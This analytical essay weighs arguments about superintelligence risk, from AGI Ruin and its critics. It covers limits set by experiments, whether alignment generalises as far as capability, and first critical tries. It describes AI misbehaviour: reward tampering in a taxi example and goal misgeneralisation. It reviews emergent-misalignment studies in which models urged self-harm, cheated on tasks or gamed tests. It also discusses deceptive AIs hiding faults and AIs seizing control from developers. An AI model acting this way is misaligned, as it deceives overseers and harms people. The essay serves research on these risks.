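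A designer can also build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. Without the correction, a satellite's clock gains about 38 millionths of a second a day, and light travels 11 kilometres in that time. Because the satellites had both clocks, the engineers could launch them before everyone agreed about the theory.

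Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. That is a modest saving, but they add that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, mapping was at least five and a half times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven. This is good evidence that people can speed up a slow step once they concentrate on it, though the step here was reading DNA, which researchers already knew how to do.

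Item 11 of *AGI Ruin* rules out only practice on the scale of a million attempts, which leaves room for a superintelligence to run some tests. Some readers credit Yudkowsky with the stronger view that it could work everything out in advance and never need a test. His scenario can be read this way, because the AI emails its designs to a laboratory and gets working machines back, with no mention of a failed batch. The weaker view, that the AI may need some tests, is easier to defend but makes the scenario less frightening, because an AI that needs tests also needs laboratories and time, and people may notice what it is doing.

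Yudkowsky and Soares write that the need for experiments is probably "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem", but they do not estimate how many tests would remain. Their claim would be true whether a project shrank from thirty years to three or from a year to five weeks.

### A ten-year project

Suppose a project takes people ten years, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for test results. If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, the six years shrink to a little over five hours, but the waiting stays the same:

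speed-up = 10 ÷ (4 + 6/10,000) ≈ 2.5

Infinitely fast thinking would give the same answer to one decimal place. Thinking ten times as fast would already make the project 2.2 times as fast, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase.

The result changes a lot if better thinking also reduces the testing. Suppose the four years consist of sixteen three-month tests, run one after another. The table starts with faster thinking and adds one improvement at a time.

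| Improvement | Waiting that remains | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking only | 4 years | 2.5 times |
| Old data answer half the questions, leaving eight tests | 2 years | 5 times |
| The eight tests run in pairs | 1 year | 10 times |
| Each test takes three weeks | 12 weeks | About 43 times |

None of these improvements is far-fetched, and together they shorten a ten-year project to less than three months. So whether someone expects experiments to hold a superintelligence back or expects it to finish in weeks, they must explain why the tests can or can't become fewer or shorter.

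Running the tests in pairs may be the hardest of these improvements, because the result of one test often determines what the next should be. If each test has two possible results, a researcher running two successive tests at the same time must set up three, the first test and a different follow-up for each result. To run ten successive tests at once, she would need to set up 1,023.

Better predictions reduce the number of tests she has to set up. If she has a 90 per cent chance of predicting each result correctly, she can set up only the ten tests on the most likely path. There is a 39 per cent chance that the first nine results all match her predictions and she finishes in one round. Otherwise, she keeps the results up to the first surprise and plans again from there. Intelligence can therefore save time even when every test is still necessary.

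### Factories and human hands

In *Contra EY*, one of the early objections to *AGI Ruin*, Sokolsky (2022) argues that a new AI would have no hands, so it would have to do its research through people. Sokolsky estimates that an AI would need at least thirty years before it could rely on robots for everything that people now supply.

Part of the estimate comes from the history of inventions. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but its engineers could draw on decades of earlier aircraft. Sokolsky thinks truly new technologies are a better guide. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years from proof of concept to sinking a warship, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the laboratory to mass production.

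These intervals depend heavily on where one starts and stops counting. Sokolsky counts forty years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but nobody could have designed one before the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. For an AI that needed only one working machine, the relevant interval would be the Wrights' four years, not the 23 that followed. A commenter on *Contra EY* pointed out that for much of the submarine's 63 years, few people were trying to build one. The history shows that inventions can take decades, but it is weak evidence that they must take at least thirty years.

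The argument about factories is stronger. Sokolsky quotes an engineer who says that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and workers must change the machinery before it can make anything else. A computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw materials, so an AI that had to make and test five designs in turn would wait at least 70 weeks. It could perhaps cut each cycle to a week, but only with new machines, which somebody would have to build first.

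Sokolsky adds that an AI that killed everyone too early would lose the workers who keep it running. Even a pencil depends on miners, loggers, sailors and power stations around the world. One commenter replied that making a few of something takes far less than a worldwide supply chain. This is true of pencils, but an AI would need a steady supply of electricity and spare parts to survive.

Needing people to do physical work hinders a secret project much more than an open one. Another commenter noted that an AI with willing human partners could probably speed up research a good deal. Companies already give AI systems access to laboratories because they want the results. Sokolsky expects a hostile AI to exploit this by spending decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains. On that view, Yudkowsky's catastrophe would still come, but much later, so people would have more time to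 prevent it.

### What added intelligence buys

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks that more intelligence can stop helping when something else is in short supply, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes.

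Amodei lists the slowness of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and the laws of physics as limits on what intelligence can achieve. Missing data limits particle physicists, for example, who have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a larger accelerator sooner.

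He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years' progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years' progress in one year. Since 1,000 years' progress in ten years would be the same average rate, his concern is delay rather than the rate itself. Some experiments must follow others, and to finish in a year, researchers would need a lot of things "to go right the first time". With ten years, they could run a vast number of projects in parallel and still give each one several tries.

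Amodei's best evidence that intelligence can replace tests is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind it in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks biologists may already know enough to make hundreds of similar discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares could use the same example. But after someone had the idea for CRISPR, laboratories still had to make it work in living cells, and researchers have been improving it ever since.

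Amodei also leaves out the kind of AI that worries Yudkowsky. His timetable assumes an AI that accepts delays from clinical trials, laws and people's reluctance to change, but a misaligned AI might ignore these constraints. In a later interview, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026), he says that an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" could perhaps go to Mars and build its own automated factories. His forecast for medicine is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hostile AI could move, though such an AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

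Several people in that discussion think he underestimates how far intelligence can go. One argues that human ability varies widely even though every brain runs on about 20 watts, so the point at which more intelligence stops helping is probably far away. Another accepts that a superintelligence would need experiments to learn how living things work, but doubts it would need nearly as many as people do. This is plausible, but none of them offers a way to estimate the number. Differences between people are good evidence that minds can be much better than average, but weaker evidence about how many experiments a better mind could skip.

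Better equipment would help too. A contributor to another discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that human-like robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. That is believable when the delay comes from people handling samples, but robots can't make a sample grow faster. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so a researcher who starts with one cell waits about twenty days for a million. A common gut bacterium can divide every twenty minutes and reach that number in under seven hours. Using bacteria would therefore save her far more time than a robot could, but she may have to wait for the human cells if she needs to know what happens in human tissue.

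### Whether skill needs contact with real problems

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that most of the delay in mastering a new domain comes from the world outside the AI. It compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars, both of which improved by repeatedly practising and learning from the resulting data. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades. A car that drives badly can kill someone, so developers could move the cars to harder roads only as they became safer.

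The comparison shows how much learning can slow when errors are dangerous, but its speed also depends on the learner. A teenager can learn to drive in about forty hours of practice on the same dangerous roads. She already knows a great deal about objects and people, and a superintelligence might start with at least as much relevant knowledge. So the twenty years reflect the limits of the cars' software as well as the danger of the roads.

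Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of how testing on old records can mislead developers. The company Epic built a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis. A more careful developer could have found this mistake by thinking about it, but more tests on the same records would have kept making the program look accurate.

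Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people are already close to the limit in some tasks, because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held up so far, since AI roughly matches the best human forecasters. The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. An AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly.

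In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself. He thinks an AI that could do AI research would become superhuman mainly at passing its developers' tests. Many people expect instead that it would quickly become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

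He argues that systems become good at what they practise. For most valuable tasks, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the task itself, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A faster learner can get more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. A simulator can't supply them either when the answer depends on what millions of customers will choose, because they haven't chosen yet. He therefore concludes that developers must put their systems to work in the real economy, sector by sector, which takes time and happens in public.

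Programming is Reed's main exception, because programmers leave their finished work on the internet. He describes a company, Mechanize, that builds practice tasks for AI. An engineer there spends about a week on each failure the company finds in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 failures would take one engineer about 190 years. A large company could hire enough engineers to finish in a year, but the AI would still be learning one skill at a time rather than gaining a general ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

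The weak point in Reed's argument is the claim that practice on one set of problems doesn't help much with others. People do well in unfamiliar places because they learn quickly once they arrive, and an AI might do the same. Reed replies that finding out whether a method of learning works in general requires testing it on a varied set of real problems. But the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that developers can improve at least some kinds of fast learning with artificial tasks. Reed's argument is more convincing about knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a new product. He concludes that superintelligence will come more slowly and more visibly than many people expect, not that it is impossible.

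### First attempts by human engineers

Yudkowsky and Soares offer space probes as evidence that people adapt when trials are expensive. Unlike programmers, probe designers can't fix faults as they go, so they take great care before launch and fit instruments they can use to run new experiments from the ground. Other projects where a full trial was expensive give some idea of how well this works.

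The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 worked on its first full trial. It fired one piece of uranium into another to make a mass large enough for a runaway chain reaction. Its designers had test-fired the gun with other materials and measured how neutrons multiply in uranium, which puts them at grade 3 for prior testing. They were confident enough to skip a full test, which would have used up scarce uranium. They did test the plutonium bomb before using it, because its explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. The uranium bomb also had plenty of room for error, since it destroyed the city even though less than 2 per cent of its uranium split.

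Nine years later, American designers with much more experience made a much larger mistake. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on the lighter form to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and treated the heavier form as almost inert. But fast neutrons break up the heavier form too, producing more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

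A laboratory measurement of how the heavier lithium behaves under fast neutrons could have shown the designers this without a full trial, if they had realized that the behavior mattered. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a better thinker could replace an expensive test with a cheap one. The case also shows how experts can feel sure of a calculation that leaves out something important.

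SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets, between 2006 and 2008, each for a different reason. On the first flight, a corroded nut let fuel leak and catch fire. On the second, liquid sloshing in a tank sent the upper stage out of control. On the third, the lower stage's engine kept pushing weakly after shutdown, and the stages collided. Engineers had run the engine on the ground, but the leftover push barely registered there because the gas producing it was at a lower pressure than the surrounding air. They lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks after the third flight.

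Rocket engineers had half a century of experience by then, and none of the failures involved unknown physics. SpaceX's engineers knew that the engine would keep producing thrust briefly after shutdown, but underestimated how long. A superintelligence might have calculated the duration correctly. It would have had more trouble predicting that the nut would fail, unless somebody had inspected it.

More money and more ground tests can improve the odds that a first attempt succeeds. NASA flew all three stages of its Saturn V moon rocket together for the first time in November 1967, and the flight succeeded. On the next flight, five months later, two engines shut down early and a third failed to restart. A first attempt may succeed partly by luck, and an engineer who gets only one attempt can't tell how much luck contributed.

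These are famous cases and not a fair sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often first attempts succeed. But they suggest that careful engineers can skip a full trial when the mechanism is simple, they have measured its parts, and a wide range of results counts as success. A self-copying molecular machine would meet none of these conditions at first. A superintelligence could look for a simpler machine, but it would still have to measure the parts.

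### Games, proofs and programs

AlphaZero constantly tested its ideas by playing games, so its success doesn't prove that thinking is enough. The rules of Go determine the effect of every move and the result of every game, so a computer can play a real game with very little computation, and AlphaZero could test its ideas as part of thinking.

Fast checking similarly explains much of the progress in mathematics and programming in 2026. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests. If each check takes one second, a system can learn from 604,800 results in the week that a laboratory may need for one. The AI may find a proof that no person would have found, which is strong evidence of reasoning ability but much weaker evidence that the AI could manage without a checker.

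Checkers also test only part of what people want. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is interesting or that the formal statement means what its author intended. Checkers miss more in programming. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems. A system that practised against those graders could keep improving its score without writing more code that people would use.

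Amodei makes a related distinction, in the interview quoted on LessWrong, between chess and Go, where "the intelligence ceiling is extremely high", and the real world, which has many "limiters". But a real-world problem can become more like a game. If a simulator predicted the behaviour of molecular machines as reliably as the rules of Go determine the result of a move, an AI could practise on it millions of times a day, and Yudkowsky's objection about the consequences of a million failures would no longer apply.

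People would first need physical tests to establish that the simulator was right. To be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred, they would have to compare about 300 of its predictions with measurements and find no errors. They could make all 300 measurements at the same time. But the test cases would have to be a fair sample of the machines that the AI later designs, and an AI searching for something entirely new would tend to design machines unlike those tested.

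## Whether good behaviour carries over as far as ability

If an AI designs a molecular machine with a faulty simulator, it can discover the fault when the machine jams. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a faulty goal gets no such warning. He therefore expects its skills to work in new domains where its good behaviour fails. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that capabilities "generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far" (item 21 in MIRI's copy). In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares calls this one of the most central technical challenges of alignment. If they are right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how an AI will behave in new domains where it could succeed on its first attempt.

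### Why a wrong goal can last

Suppose a company trains an AI to run a fleet of taxis and scores it by passengers' ratings. The company wants good service, and in training the ratings track the service closely. According to Item 16, training hard on a score does not make a system want that score, or whatever the score stood for. Training keeps anything that produces high scores. An AI that wants to serve passengers would score well, but so would one that wants high ratings, or one that wants passengers to look cheerful. The company could not tell from its training records which of these it had, much as the glue factory could not tell from its records whether the additive worked.

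Item 21 contrasts goals with beliefs. If an AI that runs taxis wrongly believes a bridge is open, its taxis get stuck, so it has a reason to correct the belief whatever its goal. But if it cares about ratings instead of passengers, nothing goes wrong by its own standards. It may eventually work out how to alter the ratings directly. By then it may know the city better than any driver, but that knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to care about the passengers.

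In item 22, Yudkowsky adds that competence has a simple core. Learning from evidence and planning ahead work for bridges, tax returns and molecules, so a system that acquires these abilities in one field can use them in others. He thinks that goodness has no such core, or at least none that training would easily find. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for the claim about competence. The human brain invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to its design, and the instructions for building it must fit in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes.

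But the same genome encodes whatever makes most people care about their children and friends, so a disposition to kindness can be compact too. This counts against the idea that goodness is too complicated to learn. It doesn't show that training would produce kindness, because an AI needs sound reasoning to score well on almost any task but can score well on most tasks without being kind.

According to item 12, a rise in intelligence is itself a drastic change of conditions because it gives the system new options. If a taxi AI cannot break into the ratings computer, its developers cannot see whether it would if it could. A problem they fixed at a lower level of intelligence may also come back at a higher one.

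*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, explains how an AI could repair its own skills but not its values. A model might accidentally learn from training to expect logarithms to begin with the digit 2. When it uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, and it tracks down the mistake. Training might also leave the model wanting to be nice and wanting people to depend on it. If it notices the second desire, it can judge that desire only by the ones it already has. It might drop either desire or blend the two into something else. It would side with its trainers only if they had already given it a strong enough wish to do so.

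The essay also argues that training can select against good values before anything in the environment changes. A system with human-like empathy might spend effort wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems was a good use of its time, and training would then favour one that just solved them. This is plausible but speculative, and the essay reports no experiment testing it.

### The analogy with human evolution

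Yudkowsky's main evidence is the one known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, through a creature's own offspring and those of its relatives. It produced people who can fly to the Moon, but who also use contraception, which works against what selection favoured. Yudkowsky adds in item 15 that this break came late and quickly. By his rough dates, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability and did not cause the break, which followed much later in a burst of new technology.

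The Goodfire essay illustrates the point about self-correction with two examples. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but hinders someone sitting a maths exam, so students try to calm down. Contraception also stops an instinct from serving reproduction as it once did, but few people regard that as a fault in themselves.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with human evolution. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in ability after which an AI is no longer aligned. Pope attributes the human jump in ability to culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the species. Before culture, nearly all that learning was lost when the animal died. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of it, culture accumulates adjustments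 about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers can't get a similar jump this way, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model and keep what it learns.

Pope also denies that people are an example of a goal failing in a new environment. Each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so modern people are new training runs of a similar brain, not people trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope adds that evolution never rewarded a brain during its lifetime for wanting descendants, whereas developers can directly reward the behaviour they want. He concludes that developers can learn almost nothing from evolution's failure.

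*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it quite a leap to conclude that understanding the mechanism behind one case makes it useless as evidence about others. If that were true, we would have to throw out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's objection also works better against the claim of a sudden jump than against item 16. Even if every person is a fresh training run, evolution still selected for one thing and produced minds that want other things.

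Pope prefers to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime, but that comparison is not wholly reassuring either. A participant in *Will capabilities generalise more* points out that people generally don't try to maximise the reward signals in their own brains, though they do value good feedback. If AIs resemble people in this, a system trained on ratings may not try to maximise its ratings, but its developers would still have to find out what goals it had learned instead.

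In any case, one example is weak evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the odds, one failure in one trial raises the estimated chance of failure next time from a half to two thirds. Even that estimate assumes the next trial is of the same kind, which Pope disputes.

Pope bases his own forecast on recent machine learning. He lists eight techniques for aligning models and eleven advances in ability, such as better use of computing power, and expects none of the 88 pairings to conflict catastrophically. The obvious reply is that these advances mostly made the same kind of system cheaper or better, whereas item 12 is about an AI that gains entirely new options. Pope does discuss faster change, in which AIs do AI research or gather their own data, and he expects developers to be able to experiment with both on weaker systems first.

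### The case that alignment carries further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He thinks most human troubles come from not knowing what we want or being unable to achieve it, and very few come from mistaking a terrible outcome for a good one.

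He also points out that developers often train language models on human preferences by attaching a small component to a large model and training it to predict which answers people will like. The component works well for its size, which suggests that the large model has already learned a good deal about human values from its training text. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and lose little, whereas caution won't help it build a machine when it is unsure how.

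Millidge makes a good case that AIs will understand what people value, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require them to misunderstand it. A capable AI could learn human values as facts about the world without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand his victim's wishes very well without trying to fulfil them. The dispute is over whether developers can make a system act on those values, and Millidge says he does not fully understand how training instils values in the kind of AI he has in mind.

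He also accepts that a judge that is right about ordinary cases may have weaknesses that a planner could find. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop any single harmful plan, but if the planner searches through a million harmful plans, about a hundred will pass, and the planner may choose one of those because it scores well. The risk grows with the planner's ability unless the judge improves too.

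Caution is limited in a similar way, since it works only when the system detects its own uncertainty. The weather models trained without any strong tropical storms forecast that record storms would weaken, and nothing in their output indicated a problem.

### The coin at the end of the level

In an experiment published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. It could still get past the obstacles, so its skill had carried over to the changed levels, but the intended goal had not. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

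The result confirms item 16 on a small scale. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned identical rewards in training, so the rewards did not favour the goal the designers intended. The agent may not have had a goal in any rich sense, since a habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour.

Once someone has thought of moving the coin, the obvious remedy is to move it in training too. If the designers moved it in 1 per cent of a million levels, the agent would meet 10,000 cases in which running to the end earned no reward. They could do this because a missed coin harms nobody. If an AI's real test is whether it seizes power when it can, the designers would have to think of the equivalent of the moved coin and then find a harmless version to train on.

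### From insecure code to harmful advice

Goals can also spread to areas where nobody wanted them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on only insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, by rewarding them for cheating on tasks, and even by using data that looked harmless.

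Domingues and colleagues measured the effect on eight models that anyone can download. They trained each on 13 sets of examples and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of the room that remained for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

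A model that gave bad answers to 20 per cent of questions before training and 44 per cent afterwards would have a shift of 0.3 (0.24 ÷ 0.8). Twelve of the 13 sets also had a control model trained on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly shifted.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes have possible explanations other than character. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the training method may have reached too little of the network.

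After training on insecure code, the original cause of the misalignment, the eight models gave an average share of misaligned answers of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, though they did become more discriminatory. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so other settings might give different results. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a little bad code will corrupt any model.

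Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict where the bad behaviour would appear. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 other prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average example. After training, prompts closer to the examples drew more malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. (The plotted points are averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts may be harder to predict.)

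The form of the examples also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but reduced misaligned answers by about half on average.

One popular explanation of the effect is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its reading, and harmful training brings out a villain. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that can be adjusted to make a model more or less malicious. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, Qureshi cautions that this gives control over behaviour without explaining a model's whole conception of evil. Li and colleagues reject the villain explanation. When they told a model to play an evil character, its malice did not fade with distance. The internal directions also differed between training sets. Those for bad medical and financial advice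 were similar in one model (0.77, where 1 is identical), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

The effect may also be less stable than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that the cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths were matched, models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

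If trained harmful behaviour fades as tasks become less like those in training, trained good behaviour may fade too, though Li and colleagues did not test that. When the harmful training came last, fading is welcome because the model returns to its earlier good behaviour. But nobody knows what a far more capable model would return to if its training in good behaviour came last, so fading would be worrying in that case.

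### Whether good traits spread as well

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In 5 per cent of the training data, they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about harm that cannot be undone. A second model had the same amount of training without this addition. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

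In a stricter experiment, the rewarded conversations were all about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests, most of them far from medicine, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated often. The good behaviour carried over to other domains, and the rewards seem to have caused this. When the researchers used their full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they compared.

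Part of the change was greater caution. The model trained on all the good traits refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the second model. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that neither model had refused. The developer did this work and relied partly on private tests, so outside confirmation would be useful.

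The team then trained models to give bad medical advice, to see whether the earlier training would limit the damage. The table shows how much each score (out of 1) fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
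| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less in the model with good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that the traits may not be the cause of this difference. The other model had received no reinforcement learning, and a large amount of any such training might make existing behaviour harder to change.

These results show that both good and bad traits can spread, but not which spread further. The falls of 0.36 and 0.46 can't be fairly compared with the average gain of 0.113 from the health training, because the ordinary model already scored 0.94 out of 1 on the alignment questions, so good training could add at most 0.06 there. The kind and amount of training also differed.

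If goodness had a single core, a model that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107, weak but higher than chance would produce. One underlying factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. So good behaviour seems to have some common basis in these models, though a much weaker one than item 22 attributes to competence.

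### Long tasks

The Goodfire essay predicts that the gap between ability and good behaviour will widen as developers train AIs on longer tasks with more freedom. The more unforeseen things an AI can do, the harder it is for its trainers to guess which goals their scores will favour. The essay offers no measurements of this. The OpenAI experiment hints at the opposite, since the model trained on good traits became less deceptive when using software tools, although nobody had rewarded it for good behaviour in that setting.

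Self-correction would matter a lot in a long task. Suppose an AI averages one mistake of skill and one lapse of conduct per 1,000 steps. Over a task of 1,000 steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake and the same chance of at least one lapse. If failed tests and broken programs let it catch 99 per cent of its mistakes, the chance that one remains uncorrected falls to about 1 per cent. If nothing alerts it to its lapses, the chance of a lapse stays at 63 per cent. An AI could therefore look equally skilled and well behaved in short tests, but leave far more lapses than mistakes uncorrected in a month's work. A second system that checked its conduct as it worked could narrow the difference.

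### From present models to a superintelligence

None of these experiments tests the change that item 12 describes. The health-only training moved good behaviour from one subject to another in a model whose ability stayed roughly the same. The beneficial-trait scores of OpenAI's models rose from one generation to the next along with their ability, but developers retrain each new model to behave well. Developers have kept up so far, but the trend can't establish whether good behaviour would have survived the rise in ability without that retraining. Corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, remains one of the weaker traits.

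Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the system may know that it is being tested. Suppose a well-meaning AI would pass 99 per cent of the time, and one waiting for a chance to take over would pass 95 per cent. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI means well by only 1.04, while a failure cuts them to a fifth. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using data from real users for 16 of their tests. Their model did better on 14 of the 16, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. But real users' requests seldom give a model a realistic chance to take over.

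*Foom & Doom 1* gives a different reason for doubt. It predicts that superintelligence will come from a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain than to a language model, and will be much more prone to scheming. On that view, the good behaviour of today's chatbots is nearly irrelevant. It estimates that over 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If they are right, the experiments are stronger evidence, especially about the next few generations of similar systems.

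Researchers could test item 12 more directly by training a small model to behave well, then making it much more capable without further training in conduct. If its behaviour got worse as its ability rose, that would support Yudkowsky's claim in a way that the coin and insecure code experiments cannot. If it still behaved well after several such increases, the result would favour Pope and Millidge's view over that range of ability. The researchers would have to stop before the model could do irreversible harm.

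## Making AI safe when one failure could be final

Researchers can make a model more capable to see whether it still behaves well, but they have to stop before it could do irreversible harm, so they never observe the case they most want to know about. Yudkowsky thinks this makes alignment extremely hard. But a task isn't hard just because failure is final. Crossing a quiet street is easy even though a mistake could kill the pedestrian, because most people have crossed many similar streets before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They generally do this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

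Yudkowsky therefore has to show that safe practice with AI would leave out something important, which he tries to do in items 13 and 14 of *AGI Ruin*.

### Problems that appear late

An AI might behave well only to deceive its developers. A weak AI can't do this convincingly, so the problem appears at some later stage. In item 13 of MIRI's copy, Yudkowsky says that if we know nothing more, we should guess that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems. Around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would then first appear in systems that may already be hiding their faults.

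Developers could try to cause the later problems early, in a laboratory. They would have to foresee each one, reproduce it in a weaker system, and find a solution that still works when the real problem arrives. Suppose there are ten late problems and developers have a 90 per cent chance of success at each step. They would have a 73 per cent chance of solving any one problem, but only about a 4 per cent chance of solving all ten if the problems are unrelated. If all ten have the same cause and one method removes it, the chance could be as high as 73 per cent. Nobody knows how many such problems there are, and Yudkowsky presents his "half" as a guess.

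Item 14 concerns an AI replacing its developers, a problem that may give no early warning because the AI can't seriously consider it until it has a real chance of succeeding. Developers can stage a pretend chance for a weaker AI and train that AI not to act on it. Yudkowsky expects this training to produce a collection of local patches, which would fail in a superintelligence that thinks very differently. He adds that the developers will be in unfamiliar conditions too, so their own methods may stop working.

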